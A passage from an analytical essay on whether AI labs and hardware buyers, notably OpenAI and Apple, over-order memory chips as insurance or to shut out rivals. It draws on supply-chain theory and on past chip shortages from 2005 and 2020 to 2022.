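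The simple rule leaves out competitors' spending, which Patel raised with Amodei. Amodei had asked whether a lab would gain much more from spending $1 trillion a year on computing power than from spending $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Amodei agreed there was some gain but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first. Labs probably do consider their rivals, then, when deciding how much to order. But a lab can fear falling behind without wanting to deprive competitors of hardware, and this fear only increases the loss from a missing unit.

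OpenAI also talks about hardware as something it could run out of. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a Washington forum in March 2026 that memory had become the bottleneck in building AI infrastructure, as electricity had been before. This is only weak evidence for the insurance view, because a company that had cornered the memory market would also have reason to complain about the shortage.

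In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Colette Kress, then the chief financial officer, called the company's commitments to suppliers "essential" for building that year's and the next year's products. These commitments more than doubled in a single quarter, according to Manufacturing Dive, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that they had reached $390 billion by November.

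Kress said customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in its next fiscal year, which covers most of 2027, but that Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. Nvidia raised its forecast to about 75% in November. If that is right, Nvidia has reserved less supply than it could sell.

The weak point in this case is its reliance on customers' forecasts. If Nvidia's current revenue is 100, customers say they want 200 next year, and in August Nvidia thought it could deliver 170. If customers were asking for 18% more than they needed, real demand would be 170 and the gap would disappear.

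Companies that don't compete in AI also have reason to reserve hardware early. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) advised ordinary businesses to request multiyear allocations, sign contracts that specify exact quantities, and lock in prices wherever suppliers allow it. A hospital or carmaker that follows this advice has no reason to shut out a frontier lab. The article doesn't show how many companies have followed it, but it shows that fear of a shortage is enough to justify the kind of contract that looks suspicious when an AI company signs it.

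### How a shortage inflates orders

Buyers may also exaggerate their needs to get a bigger share of a scarce supply. Suppose a supplier has 100 units and two customers who each need 80, and it divides the units in proportion to orders. If both order 80, each gets 50. If one orders 160 and the other still orders 80, the first gets about 67 and the second about 33.

The second customer will probably learn from this and order 160 too, which brings both back to 50. Neither customer has gained anything, but the supplier now has orders for 320 units when they need only 160 between them.

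| Orders | Deliveries | Total orders | True need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | 50 and 50 | 160 | 160 |
| 160 and 80 | 67 and 33 | 240 | 160 |
| 160 and 160 | 50 and 50 | 320 | 160 |

This is shortage gaming, and Lee and colleagues showed that rational buyers do it. In their model, several identical buyers place orders before anyone knows how much the supplier will produce. If output falls short of total orders, the supplier rations it in proportion to their orders. Otherwise, each buyer receives everything it ordered and bears the cost of any surplus. The buyers order more than they would under the newsvendor rule because each expects the supplier to cut its order, but the risk of a full delivery keeps them from ordering without limit.

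That risk is much smaller if a buyer can cancel. Lee and colleagues list free returns and generous cancellation terms among the causes of gaming, and few terms are more generous than those of a letter of intent. OpenAI could therefore have named a huge number of wafers in its letters to Samsung and SK hynix just to get a good place in line. This would help OpenAI only if the two makers allocated output based on such letters, which would be foolish without checking what the customer needs.

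Orders become more exaggerated as they pass from one company to the next. Suppose a lab needs 100 units of computing power and orders 125 from a cloud company to be safe. The cloud company adds its own 25% and orders 156 from Nvidia, which adds another 25% and orders memory for 195. The memory maker receives orders for almost twice the real need, although no company added more than a quarter. When the shortage eases, all three may stop ordering extra at about the same time, which would make orders fall much faster than the use of AI.

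This amplification is called the bullwhip effect. Procter & Gamble noticed it in diapers, where distributors' orders swung more than changes in consumer demand could explain. Lee and colleagues also mention a common belief that demand for DRAM is much more volatile than demand for computers. Besides gaming, they blame three causes: companies read a jump in sales as a sign of more to come, save up orders and place them all at once, and stock up when prices are low. They found that the first of these gets worse as delivery times get longer, which is a problem for an industry whose factories take years to build.

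*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* looked for gaming in the records of one supplier and 73 stores, covering 3,251 products over 1,370 days. When the supplier ran low, the stores rushed to build up private stocks, which increased the measured bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. This is good evidence that gaming happens in practice, but that it caused only a modest part of the swings in orders. AI companies could behave differently, since their orders are larger and the shortage has lasted longer.

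Long contracts are one of the standard remedies for exaggerated orders. Lee and colleagues describe an arrangement where the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then has to buy the final amount. They also recommend reserving capacity early and telling customers how much the supplier can produce. Huang gave a similar reason for publishing Nvidia's growth forecast a year ahead, saying that customers, investors and suppliers would then all be working from the same information. A buyer who has to pay for every unit has less reason to exaggerate than one who can walk away, even though a binding contract for several years may look like hoarding.

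Another way to stop customers from gaining by inflating their orders is to divide scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. But this puts a new AI company at a disadvantage, because it has no past sales.

### Orders that pay for factories

Defenders can go beyond excusing large orders and argue that these orders benefit everyone, because suppliers build more factories when customers promise to buy the output.

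Suppose a memory factory costs 100. It will bring in 160 if the AI boom continues and 20 if the boom ends, and the maker thinks the two are equally likely. The expected income is 90, so the maker won't build. If a buyer guarantees the factory an income of at least 60, the expected income rises to 110 and the maker goes ahead. The guarantee costs the buyer 40 if the boom ends, or 20 on average, which may be a good price for a factory that would not otherwise exist. If the boom continues, competitors may get some of the extra memory too.

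The clearest recent case involves substrates, the layered bases that connect a chip to its circuit board. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that the Taiwanese maker Kinsus would expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by a factor of more than 3.5. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028. The agreement adds to the world's supply and reserves the addition for Nvidia. If Kinsus would not have expanded without it, AMD and other chip designers lose nothing, unless the new lines use up machines and materials that another substrate maker needed. They lose supply if Kinsus would have built some of the same capacity anyway and sold it to them.

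Promises to buy also help companies borrow for data centers. The cloud company Nebius can raise money on Meta's credit because Meta has agreed to take any accelerators that Nebius cannot sell, one of its executives told The Information. Nvidia similarly agrees to pay for part of smaller cloud companies' capacity if nobody else does, in return for a share of the revenue above a fixed level.

Anthropic's own buildout relies on such promises. According to the research institute Epoch AI, investors lent about $35 billion to buy Google accelerators for Anthropic and about $15.2 billion more to build data centers that Anthropic leases from Fluidstack. Google backs the data center loans in case Fluidstack stops paying rent. This is strong evidence that Google is not trying to deprive Anthropic of hardware, even though it has a motive and the means to shut out other labs. However, Google also makes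 money as Anthropic's supplier, which gives it a reason to keep this particular competitor in business.

But new data centers use memory without producing any, so where memory is the bottleneck, money spent on them mostly increases competition for the existing supply. The argument is strongest for contracts that lead a supplier to build a factory, and even those add supply only after the factory opens. Memory ordered in 2026 for delivery in 2027 has to come from existing plants or ones already under construction. Kress said the largest part of Nvidia's commitments falls in the first three years, so a good share of them probably covers output that other buyers could have had.

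### Shutting rivals out by accident

Buying extra units as insurance can hurt a competitor as much as a deliberate plan to shut it out. Suppose suppliers have 200 units, and two companies each expect to need 100, with the same uncertainty as before. The richer company signs first and takes 125. The other gets 75 at most, which has only about a one-in-five chance of being enough. The richer company followed the newsvendor rule and made no sacrifice, but the poorer one may have to cancel its product.

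In *Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance*, Bolton and Whinston (1993) studied a similar problem among companies that compete for a limited input. They found that a company that merges with its supplier reduces its own risk of shortage but may increase the risk for other companies. Reserving a supplier's capacity for years can affect other customers in much the same way, even without a merger.

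The poorer company could try to reserve 125 units itself, but suppliers increasingly want prepayments or guaranteed payments over several years. Kress said that even frontier labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support, and Nvidia has put its own credit behind some of their projects. A lab that cannot find such a backer may go without hardware that a richer company is holding just in case.

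Separate reserves also tie up more hardware than a shared one would. If both companies follow the rule, they want 50 spare units between them. If their needs vary independently, a shared reserve of about 36 would give the same protection, because one company will often have some left when the other runs short. The saving is smaller if an AI boom or slump hits both at once. Companies can get some of this benefit by selling or renting out what they don't need, without having to trust each other with a shared reserve.

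### Telling the motives apart

A buyer can want insurance and also benefit from the harm to its rivals. Suppose the cloud company that should order 125 units also gains 5 from every unit it takes, because that unit no longer reaches a competitor. Its best order rises to 138. An outsider who saw the order could not tell that the extra 13 units were added for this reason, since a company with no interest in its rivals would also order 138 if the standard deviation of its need were 46 instead of 30. Determining the buyer's motive therefore requires looking at its other behavior as well as the size of its order.

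| Observation | Insurance predicts | Exclusion predicts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale of surplus | The buyer sells to anyone once it knows its own needs | The buyer turns down good offers from rivals | The supplier may forbid resale |
| Exclusivity clauses | The buyer reserves a share for itself | The buyer pays the supplier to refuse others | A buyer that financed a factory has good reason to claim its output |
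| Idle stock | Stocks shrink as the shortage eases | Stocks stay large while rivals still need the hardware | Accelerators may be waiting for electricity |
| Payment above value in use | The buyer pays no more than a unit is worth to it, including as a reserve | The buyer pays more and recovers the difference through harm to rivals | Outsiders rarely know what a unit is worth to the buyer |

Resale is probably the most useful of these, because it can be observed in the market and a company trying to shut competitors out has a strong reason to avoid it. Kress told investors that Nvidia's risk in backing AI labs was limited because it could move the hardware to other customers. Her remark suggests that Nvidia sees a surplus as something to sell, although she was trying to reassure shareholders and did not name the customers.

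The wording of an exclusive deal affects whether it can be explained as insurance. Kinsus has dedicated some of its capacity to Nvidia and can still serve AMD from the rest. A promise not to serve AMD at all would be much harder to explain that way. Nvidia's deal for a SoftBank Energy site in Portsmouth is closer to such a promise. The site will have 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI to use, and Nvidia has secured it "to exclusively host" its own hardware. OpenAI is designing its own accelerator, Jalapeño, which the clause would presumably keep out. But Nvidia is putting its money and credit behind the site, and many lenders would ask for something in return.

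Nvidia shows little sign of holding idle stock. It held $32 billion of inventory in the summer of 2026, just before a major product launch. That is about three and a half months of sales, measured at cost, based on the revenue and profit margin it forecast for the following quarter. Kress also said that cloud companies were using all of their Nvidia hardware, though Nvidia has an interest in saying so. Neither the inventory figure nor Kress's statement covers the memory and packaging that Nvidia has reserved but not yet received, where most of any excess would be.

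Idle stock is also an unreliable sign that a company is trying to hurt its rivals. The buyer in the newsvendor example has no such motive, but still has stock left over four times out of five. And Salop pointed out that companies that overbuy to hurt their rivals usually use the extra input.

Paying more for hardware than it is worth to use is the closest thing to proof that a company is trying to shut rivals out, because only harm to rivals could make up the loss. It is also the hardest evidence to establish. In the example, the company is right to buy the 125th unit even though it has an 80% chance of going unused. A frontier lab that believes it is in a race may also put an enormous value on releasing its next model a few months earlier, so a price that looks absurd to a phone maker could be well below what the memory is worth to the lab.

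## Evidence from earlier and parallel chip shortages

Motives are easier to judge after a shortage has ended, when accounts and market shares show what the buying achieved. Apple bought huge amounts of flash memory in 2005, and companies in many industries scrambled for chips between 2020 and 2022. Two episodes from early 2026 are harder to judge because they are recent, but they involve the same memory makers as the AI boom. In one, an anonymous source accused Apple of buying up phone memory to keep it from other phone makers. In the other, the memory makers began checking their customers for hoarding.

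| Case | Excess | Sacrifice | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's flash memory, 2005 | Probably, for a few months | No sign | Not of its main competitors, possibly of small ones |
| Chip buyers, 2020–2022 | Yes, at least in memory | No sign | Yes, but mostly of companies in other industries |
| Apple's phone memory, 2026 | Unproven | One anonymous source alleges it | Unproven, though rivals' costs rose |
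| Memory makers' customers, early 2026 | Sellers suspected it | No sign | Some small buyers, mainly because sellers favor large ones |

### Apple's flash memory in 2005

In September 2005 Apple launched the iPod nano, a music player that stored songs on NAND flash instead of a small hard disk. AppleInsider's *iPod nano Special Report* cited market researchers who put the price of flash at about $45 per gigabyte. At that price, the 4-gigabyte nano, which sold for $249, needed about $180 worth of flash. According to earlier reports, Apple had agreed to take up to 40% of Samsung's flash output for the second half of the year in return for a large discount, which some analysts guessed was 50%.

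That would have saved Apple $90 on each 4-gigabyte player. A competitor that paid the full price for flash and also charged $249 would have had $69 left for the other parts, the retailer's margin and its own profit.

Other makers of music players soon complained. A Korean trade group alleged that Apple was paying 10% to 50% less than the market price for flash, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Korea trade group eyeing Samsung/Apple flash deal* (2005). Hsu and Lam reported in *Taiwan-based MP3 player vendors said to get the double whammy from Apple* that Taiwanese makers were considering raising the prices of their 1-gigabyte players, partly because Apple was buying so much flash.

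The most prominent critic was Sim Wong Hoo, chief executive of Creative, a Singaporean competitor. Engadget's *Creative CEO upset that Apple created a flash memory shortage* (2005) reported that he blamed Samsung's deal with Apple for an industry-wide shortage. Sim expected Creative to have trouble keeping several of its players in stock over the holidays and said that makers of cheap players had already gone out of business.

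The complaints suggest that Apple's buying hurt its rivals, but they are evidence against the idea that Apple made a sacrifice to do so, because the Korean makers accused it of paying too little for its flash. When Sim said of the failed companies that "it's very hard to face this pressure", he could have meant Apple's low prices as easily as a lack of chips. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission looked into the sales, but one of its officials said that no competitor had complained to it, according to Computerwoche's *Global Dispatches*.

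Apple's best-known deal came in November, almost a month after Sim's complaint, so it cannot have caused the shortage he described. Apple (2005) announced that Hynix (now SK hynix), Intel, Micron, Samsung and Toshiba would supply it with flash through 2010, and it would prepay them a total of $1.25 billion. Steve Jobs, then chief executive, said Apple wanted to make "as many of our wildly popular iPods as the market demands". An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Apple secures flash memory supply deals for iPod* estimated that Apple was using about a quarter of the world's NAND flash.

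Some of this money supported new production. On the same day, Intel and Micron announced a joint venture to make flash memory, with each initially investing $1.2 billion. Apple promised each of them $250 million for a large part of the venture's output. As with Nvidia's substrate deal with Kinsus, competitors lost supply only if Intel and Micron would have built the factory without Apple's money.

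The prepayment also cost Apple much less than $1.25 billion. At the end of 2006 Apple told investors that it had not yet used any of the money, which would count toward purchases over the life of the agreements. In effect, Apple had lent its suppliers the money. At 5% interest, lending that much for a year costs about $63 million, less than 5% of Apple's operating profit in the last quarter of 2006. A secure supply of flash could easily have been worth that to Apple even if Apple had had no competitors.

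The best evidence of over-ordering comes from the market research firm iSuppli, which said in February 2006 that Apple and many other large buyers had ordered too much flash at the end of 2005 because they feared running short. According to AppleInsider's *Did Apple overbook its NAND flash inventory*, buyers' stocks then swelled, sales slowed after the holidays, buyers cut their orders and prices fell. Shortages end this way when buyers have ordered extra as insurance, and in this case it took only a few months.

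Sim's company had a much better holiday season than he had predicted. Creative (2006) reported its highest quarterly revenue in five years for the last three months of 2005 and said it had sold more MP3 players than a year before. But its profit fell from $25.5 million to $1.3 million, excluding one-off items, so it may have been paying more for flash or charging less for its players.

Creative's big losses came in the next quarter, during a glut of flash. It lost $114 million, which it partly blamed on the fall in flash prices that had reduced its sales and forced it to write down its inventory.

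Apple's market share doesn't suggest that it shut out its main rivals either. Apple entered the American market for flash-based players in 2005 and had 46.3% of it by the end of June, according to The Register's *Apple share of MP3 player market to shrink... sort of* (2005). MacDailyNews' *Beleaguered Creative waves white flag* (2005) put Apple's share of all MP3 players at 75% that August, before the nano went on sale. It was about the same, at 75.6%, in the second quarter of 2006, according to BetaNews' *iPod Continues to Dominate Industry* (2006).

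In the year to August 2007, when the supply agreements still had three years to run, Apple's market share fell from 72% to 69%, while its closest competitor, SanDisk, rose from 9% to 11%. The Los Angeles Times' *IPod rival is happy to nibble at Apple* points out that SanDisk made its own flash. SanDisk's chief executive said the company could get flash more cheaply than Jobs could, according to MacDailyNews' *SanDisk CEO* (2006). Owning a flash factory was not enough to succeed, however, since Samsung also owned one and had only 2.5% of the market.

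Apple's share might have fallen faster without the agreements, and these figures provide little information about small makers that closed. But they show that Apple was already dominant before the agreements, so it is hard to argue that the agreements made it dominant.

The idea that Apple wanted to deprive its rivals comes in large part from a magazine profile of Tim Cook, who ran its operations. In *The genius behind Steve*, Lashinsky (2008) wrote that Apple's cash allowed Cook to "lock in suppliers and club competitors", and that the prepayments had effectively cornered the market in one kind of memory. These are Lashinsky's own words, written three years later, and he quotes nobody at Apple saying anything similar. Any harm to rivals was most likely a side effect of Apple's buying, though Apple probably did not mind it.

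### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

The pandemic raised demand for electronics just as lockdowns, factory fires and winter storms interrupted chip production. In March 2021 Mark Liu, then the chairman of TSMC, attributed part of the shortage to his customers' behavior. He said tension between the United States and China had led some companies to double up on orders, according to Caixin's *U.S.-China Tensions Worsen Chip Crunch, TSMC Chairman Says* (2021). Others had rushed to fill the gap Huawei left in the market when American sanctions crippled its consumer business.

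Later that year Liu told TIME that people were "definitely accumulating chips who-knows-where in the supply chain", Taiwan News reported. His team had found that customers were receiving more chips than they were selling on in phones, games consoles and other products. TSMC then moved some supply to the customers it thought really needed it, according to Verdict.

This method can detect excess chips but can't show why they are there. If TSMC ships 100 chips and the products sold contain 85, the other 15 could be in a hoarder's warehouse, but they could also be with a distributor, on an assembly line, or in phones that have not yet reached a shop. Liu also had some incentive to blame customers, since the obvious alternative explanation was that chipmakers had built too few factories.

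In September 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked chip producers and buyers for information, partly to identify "potential inconsistent demand signals", according to the official notice quoted in *BIS Seeks Comments on Semiconductor Supply Chain Risks* (Calvaruso, 2021). Orders that exceed a buyer's real needs would be one example. Answering was voluntary, but more than 150 companies responded, including nearly every major chip producer.

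The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (January 2022) pointed to a real shortage of chips. Median demand for the chips that buyers named was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. Chip factories had been running at over 90% of capacity since mid-2020, and the department concluded that the main problem was a lack of factory capacity.

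Liu could still have been right, even though a company with five days' supply of a chip is not hoarding that chip. The department's inventory figure covers only the chips that were hardest to get, and a company with a full warehouse had little reason to say so. A shortage of one part can also cause others to pile up, because a carmaker waiting for a microcontroller has to store the other chips meant for the same car. The 17% rise in demand is less reliable than the inventory figure, because buyers who inflate their orders probably also inflate the demand they report to the government.

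The memory slump that followed is better evidence of excess. During the pandemic, memory makers' customers ordered too much and built up stockpiles. When their own sales slowed, they used up this stock instead of buying more. By the end of 2022, memory sales had fallen by almost a third and prices had collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding*. Samsung and SK hynix cut production.

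Stockpiling alone can cause a fall of that size. Suppose buyers use 100 chips a month and add 200 to their stock over ten months, so they order 120 a month. If they then use up those 200 chips over the next ten months, they order only 80 a month. Their orders have fallen by a third, even though they still use 100 chips a month. In 2022 demand for computers was falling too, so stockpiles probably explain only part of the crash.

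The memory glut doesn't show that buyers of other chips were hoarding. The Department of Commerce found the worst shortages in older logic chips, analog chips and optoelectronics (mainly sensors), which are made on different production lines from memory chips.

Carmakers that couldn't get enough chips produced nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, which some analysts thought had cost them over $210 billion in revenue, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. But a phone or PC maker that had stockpiled chips gained nothing when a car factory closed, because it didn't compete with carmakers. Fear of losing supply is a more convincing motive for the stockpiling than shutting out competitors. Huawei, for example, spent billions on a two-year supply of American chips as it faced sanctions, according to TechSpot's *TSMC chairman claims some companies are sitting on chip stockpiles*.

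### Apple and phone memory in 2026

In April 2026 TechSpot reported that Apple was buying nearly all the available mobile DRAM, the low-power memory that phones use. Apple was reportedly paying unusually high prices and accepting lower operating profits to limit rivals' supply. If true, this is a clear example of sacrifice, but the claim came from one unnamed source in South Korea cited by local media.

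Daishin Securities, a Korean brokerage, then made a similar claim in a research note. In *Daishin Securities*, an article for the hardware site Wccftech, Saleem wrote that the note confirmed at least part of the rumor. According to his summary, Apple was hoarding memory to stop competitors from reaching their sales targets, while raising its own target to 240 million iPhones. The note counts as confirmation only if Daishin had its own information, since an analyst who had read the Korean reports could have written much the same thing.

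Saleem also described Ming-Chi Kuo, a TF Securities analyst well known for his Apple forecasts, as the apparent architect of the strategy. But Kuo had recommended a different strategy, arguing in January that Apple could gain market share by absorbing the higher cost of memory instead of raising its prices. A company that does this earns less on each phone but doesn't need to buy more memory than its phones require. Kuo's advice is also not evidence of what Apple did.

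Apple kept its prices down for a while. When Microsoft raised the price of its 12-inch Surface Pro from $799 to $1,049, Apple was still selling a MacBook Air for $999. But in late June, Apple raised the price of a MacBook Pro from $1,699 to $1,999 and its cheapest laptop, the MacBook Neo, from $599 to $699, as Oreskovic reported in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip* (2026). Cook, then Apple's chief executive, called the increases "unavoidable".

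Jagabathula (2026), in *NYU Stern pricing expert*, attributed the price increases mainly to the memory chip shortage. The increases covered iPads and several other products, but not yet the iPhone.

The price increases show that Apple was not willing to absorb the cost of memory in all its products, although Kuo had suggested it could. They are weaker evidence against the claim that Apple was depriving its rivals of memory. In Salop and Scheffman's theory, a company that makes its rivals' inputs more expensive profits partly by raising its own prices. Even a company with a large stock of cheap memory has reason to charge more when replacing each chip it uses will be expensive. Still, Apple's laptops use the same low-power DRAM as its phones, so if Apple had just bought nearly all of the supply, it should not have been short in June.

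The claim has practical problems too. Apple cannot have bought nearly all the world's mobile DRAM, since Samsung makes both memory and phones and would hardly have left its own phones without memory. The source probably meant the supply that was not already committed under large contracts. Cook had told investors that a lack of advanced processors from TSMC was holding Apple back. Without more processors, Apple could not have used much extra memory in iPhones, so most of it would have sat in storage.

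Apple had an ordinary reason to buy more memory. Jagabathula notes that Apple's most powerful on-device AI model needs at least 12 gigabytes, more than many existing iPhones have. Raising each phone's memory from 8 gigabytes to 12 means Apple needs 50% more memory to make the same number of phones.

Other companies in the phone business were struggling that spring. TechSpot reported that MediaTek and Qualcomm, which design processors for many of Apple's competitors, had cut shipments of some phone chips by 15 to 20 million units. The reported reasons were higher memory costs and weaker demand. The AI boom would have raised memory costs regardless of what Apple did.

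According to Saleem, the Daishin note also said that Apple's buying had caused panic among Chinese phone makers, which started stockpiling memory themselves. This claim depends on his summary of a single note, but the stockpiling is plausible even if the rumor about Apple was false. A phone maker that believes Apple is about to buy up the supply will order early, and its orders worsen the shortage for everyone else.

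### The memory makers' checks on customers

By January 2026 Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were trying to stop customers from hoarding memory, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). They asked customers who would ultimately receive the memory and how much each recipient had ordered. An executive at a GPU and server supplier said the makers also asked whether the demand was real, because in a shortage "some people will overbook or stockpile more than they need". Tom's Hardware's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding* quotes the executive at greater length.

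Knowing the final customer helps a memory maker spot orders it would otherwise count more than once. Suppose a cloud company needs 100 servers and asks three server builders for offers. Each builder fears winning the contract without having enough memory to fulfill it, so each orders enough for 100 servers. If all three order from Samsung, it sees demand for 300 servers until it asks who the servers are for and learns that all three orders are for the same customer.

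The check fails if one builder orders from Samsung, another from SK hynix and the third from Micron. Each maker then sees a real customer with a real project and approves the order. The makers could catch this only by comparing their customers' orders. But they are competitors, and Tom's Hardware corrected its article to clarify that they were acting independently.

The checks show that the memory makers considered over-ordering serious enough to risk annoying their customers. The reports give no figures for padded or rejected orders, so they don't show how common over-ordering was. The worry was that stockpiles would disrupt the market later, and the executive did not suggest that buyers were trying to hurt their rivals.

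Memory makers have their own reasons to prevent stockpiling. They learned from the 2022 glut that customers who stockpile one year can order less the next. Padded orders also make it harder to decide how many factories to build. Tom's Hardware suggests that the makers will invest more confidently if they can trust that orders reflect real demand.

When customers stockpile memory while prices are rising, the makers also lose money. Contract prices almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026, so a customer that bought an extra three months' supply at the end of 2025 paid only a little more than half the first-quarter price. The maker lost the difference, and the customer could compete with the maker by reselling the surplus.

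A small electronics maker could pass every check and still get no memory, because the checks are meant to catch buyers who order more than they need and wouldn't stop a cloud company with an enormous but genuine need. Tom's Hardware hopes that the checks will help small buyers by preventing large companies from taking more than they need, but large companies may need nearly all of the supply. An employee of a memory maker told Nikkei that demand from AI chip developers was already several times larger than everyone else's, which left the leading makers without the capacity to focus on smaller brands, especially those that had "brutally cut prices and slashed orders" when the market was weak.

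The checks also make the accusation against Apple harder to believe. If the makers were still enforcing them in April, they either looked at Apple's orders and concluded that Apple needed the memory, or chose not to check because Apple was paying so much.

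## Did OpenAI order more memory than it could use?

OpenAI is the best-known suspected case of hoarding. On October 1, 2025, three months before the memory makers started checking their customers, it announced partnerships with Samsung and SK hynix "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer start is one silicon disc entering production. The two makers together were starting about 1.1 million a month at the time, according to Korean estimates in DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift*. A firm order for 900,000 would have taken about four-fifths of that.

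### What the companies signed

Samsung and SK hynix each signed only a letter of intent with OpenAI, not a firm order. A year later, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) described the 900,000 wafers as "a production target, not a binding order".

The three companies described the figure of 900,000 wafers differently. OpenAI (2025) said the two makers planned to scale up production to that level. Samsung (2025) called it OpenAI's projected demand, qualified it with "up to", and promised only to "contribute toward meeting this need". SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, applied the same number to HBM alone and noted that it was more than double the industry's entire HBM capacity. OpenAI and Samsung gave no price, starting date or split between the makers.

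The date came from Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's chief policy adviser, who said OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers "in 2029", according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). Taken literally, that is 900,000 for the whole year, or 75,000 a month. Kim probably meant a monthly rate that OpenAI would reach in 2029, since all three companies gave the figure per month and Maeil Business Newspaper's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI* reported up to 900,000 a month "by 2029".

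Kim also said that the makers would in theory need about two new factories, according to Asia Business Daily's *Up to 900,000 Wafers Ordered Monthly by OpenAI*. This supports reading the 900,000 wafers as a monthly figure, because 900,000 a year is only 75,000 a month, which would hardly require two factories. But two factories could produce 900,000 a month only if each was nearly as big as all of SK hynix's existing ones together, so Kim presumably expected existing factories to supply much of the memory.

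Everyone involved had a reason to prefer a large number. OpenAI wanted suppliers to expand, and the memory makers could show investors and other customers how much demand they had. The government wanted to help the makers raise money for new factories, and President Lee Jae-myung told officials to consider easing the rules that separate industrial companies from banks. An industry source told ZDNet Korea that the figure reflected OpenAI's outlook for the next five to ten years.

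### Where the 40% comes from

The claim that OpenAI had reserved 40% of the world's DRAM comes from dividing 900,000 wafers a month by total world production. The research firm TechInsights told Tom's Hardware that the world would produce 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month in 2025.

Other estimates of world output give a different share. NewKerala's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI* puts it at 60%, which implies world output of only 1.5 million wafers a month. That is plausible. If Samsung and SK hynix made 1.1 million and had about 70% of the market, as Reuters reported, the total would be about 1.6 million. But market shares usually measure revenue, and smaller makers may use more wafers for each dollar they earn, so the total could be higher.

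The bigger problem is that the division compares a target for 2029 with production in 2025. If the makers built enough new factories to add all 900,000 wafers to TechInsights' total, OpenAI's share would be 29% and other buyers would have as much memory as before. If the makers added nothing, OpenAI would take 40% and leave 60% for everyone else. The letters are therefore little evidence of how much memory other companies would lose.

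OpenAI's share of memory could also be smaller than its share of wafers, because HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. If OpenAI used all of its wafers for HBM and everyone else made ordinary DRAM, 40% of the wafers would produce only about 18% of the memory. Other buyers would still lose the use of all those wafers.

### Did the suppliers know about each other?

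The accusation that OpenAI misled its suppliers depends on Tom's claim that neither maker knew how much the other was promising. By the evening of October 1, both certainly knew OpenAI was dealing with the other. That day, the chairmen of Samsung and SK joined Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a meeting with the president, and both groups published the same figure.

Samsung and SK probably knew earlier. Financial News' *Samsung and SK, Korea's Top Two Conglomerates, Become Twin Engines* (2025) reported that the two groups and OpenAI held a series of three-way meetings before they saw President Lee. Samsung's chairman had met Altman earlier that year to discuss joining Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, and SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, had met him several times since 2023. According to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Sam Altman*, Lee spoke of a letter "signed by the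 three companies". This was loose wording, as *Samsung, SK join Altman's Stargate AI chip project* (Jie, 2025) described separate signings at the two headquarters.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. OpenAI may have kept each maker's terms from the other during the negotiations, as buyers often do, and neither maker may have known how OpenAI planned to divide its demand. Chey said it was as if OpenAI were asking a single company to handle half the world's memory supply. But any surprise would have hurt the makers little, since a letter of intent left both free to ask for a higher price or withdraw the next day.

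### How many wafers a data center needs

Burch made the best attempt to show that OpenAI asked for too much, estimating that it would need less than 30% of the wafers it planned to buy. The calculation contains a mistake, but correcting it makes OpenAI's request look even larger compared with its needs.

Burch starts with 900,000 wafers a month for 12 months, or 10.8 million wafers. Burch then estimates the need from a plan for 10 gigawatts of data centers filled with Nvidia's GB200 boards. Each board has two GPUs and one general-purpose processor. Each GPU has eight stacks of HBM, and each stack contains eight 3-gigabyte dies, so a GPU uses 64 dies. After allowing for defects and the unusable edge of the wafer, Burch estimates that those 64 dies take up 15% of a wafer. The processor uses another 480 gigabytes of low-power DRAM, or 240 dies of 2 gigabytes each, which take up 20% of a wafer.

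| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HBM for one board | 2 GPUs × 15% | 30% of a wafer |
| Other memory for one board | 240 smaller dies | 20% of a wafer |
| Power for one board | 120 kilowatts ÷ 36 boards in a rack | 3.3 kilowatts |
| Boards in 10 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts ÷ 3.3 kilowatts | 3 million |
| Wafers for 10 gigawatts | 3 million × 50% | 1.5 million |

In the last step, Burch multiplies half a wafer by 6 million GPUs to get 3 million wafers. But half a wafer already covers both GPUs on a board, so the correct multiplier is 3 million boards. That gives a need of 1.5 million wafers, or 14% of the supply. By this method, OpenAI asked for about seven times what it needed, not three and a half times as Burch calculated.

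Other assumptions could change the result, but by much less. Burch's die sizes imply that HBM takes a little under twice the wafer area of other memory. If it takes three times the area, the need rises to about 2 million wafers. The need would be lower if 10 gigawatts held four to five million GPUs, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated, rather than the 6 million Burch assumes.

The calculation also leaves out ordinary servers and replacements for chips that fail or become outdated. Even if these doubled the amount of memory OpenAI needed, it would still have asked for more than twice as much as it could use.

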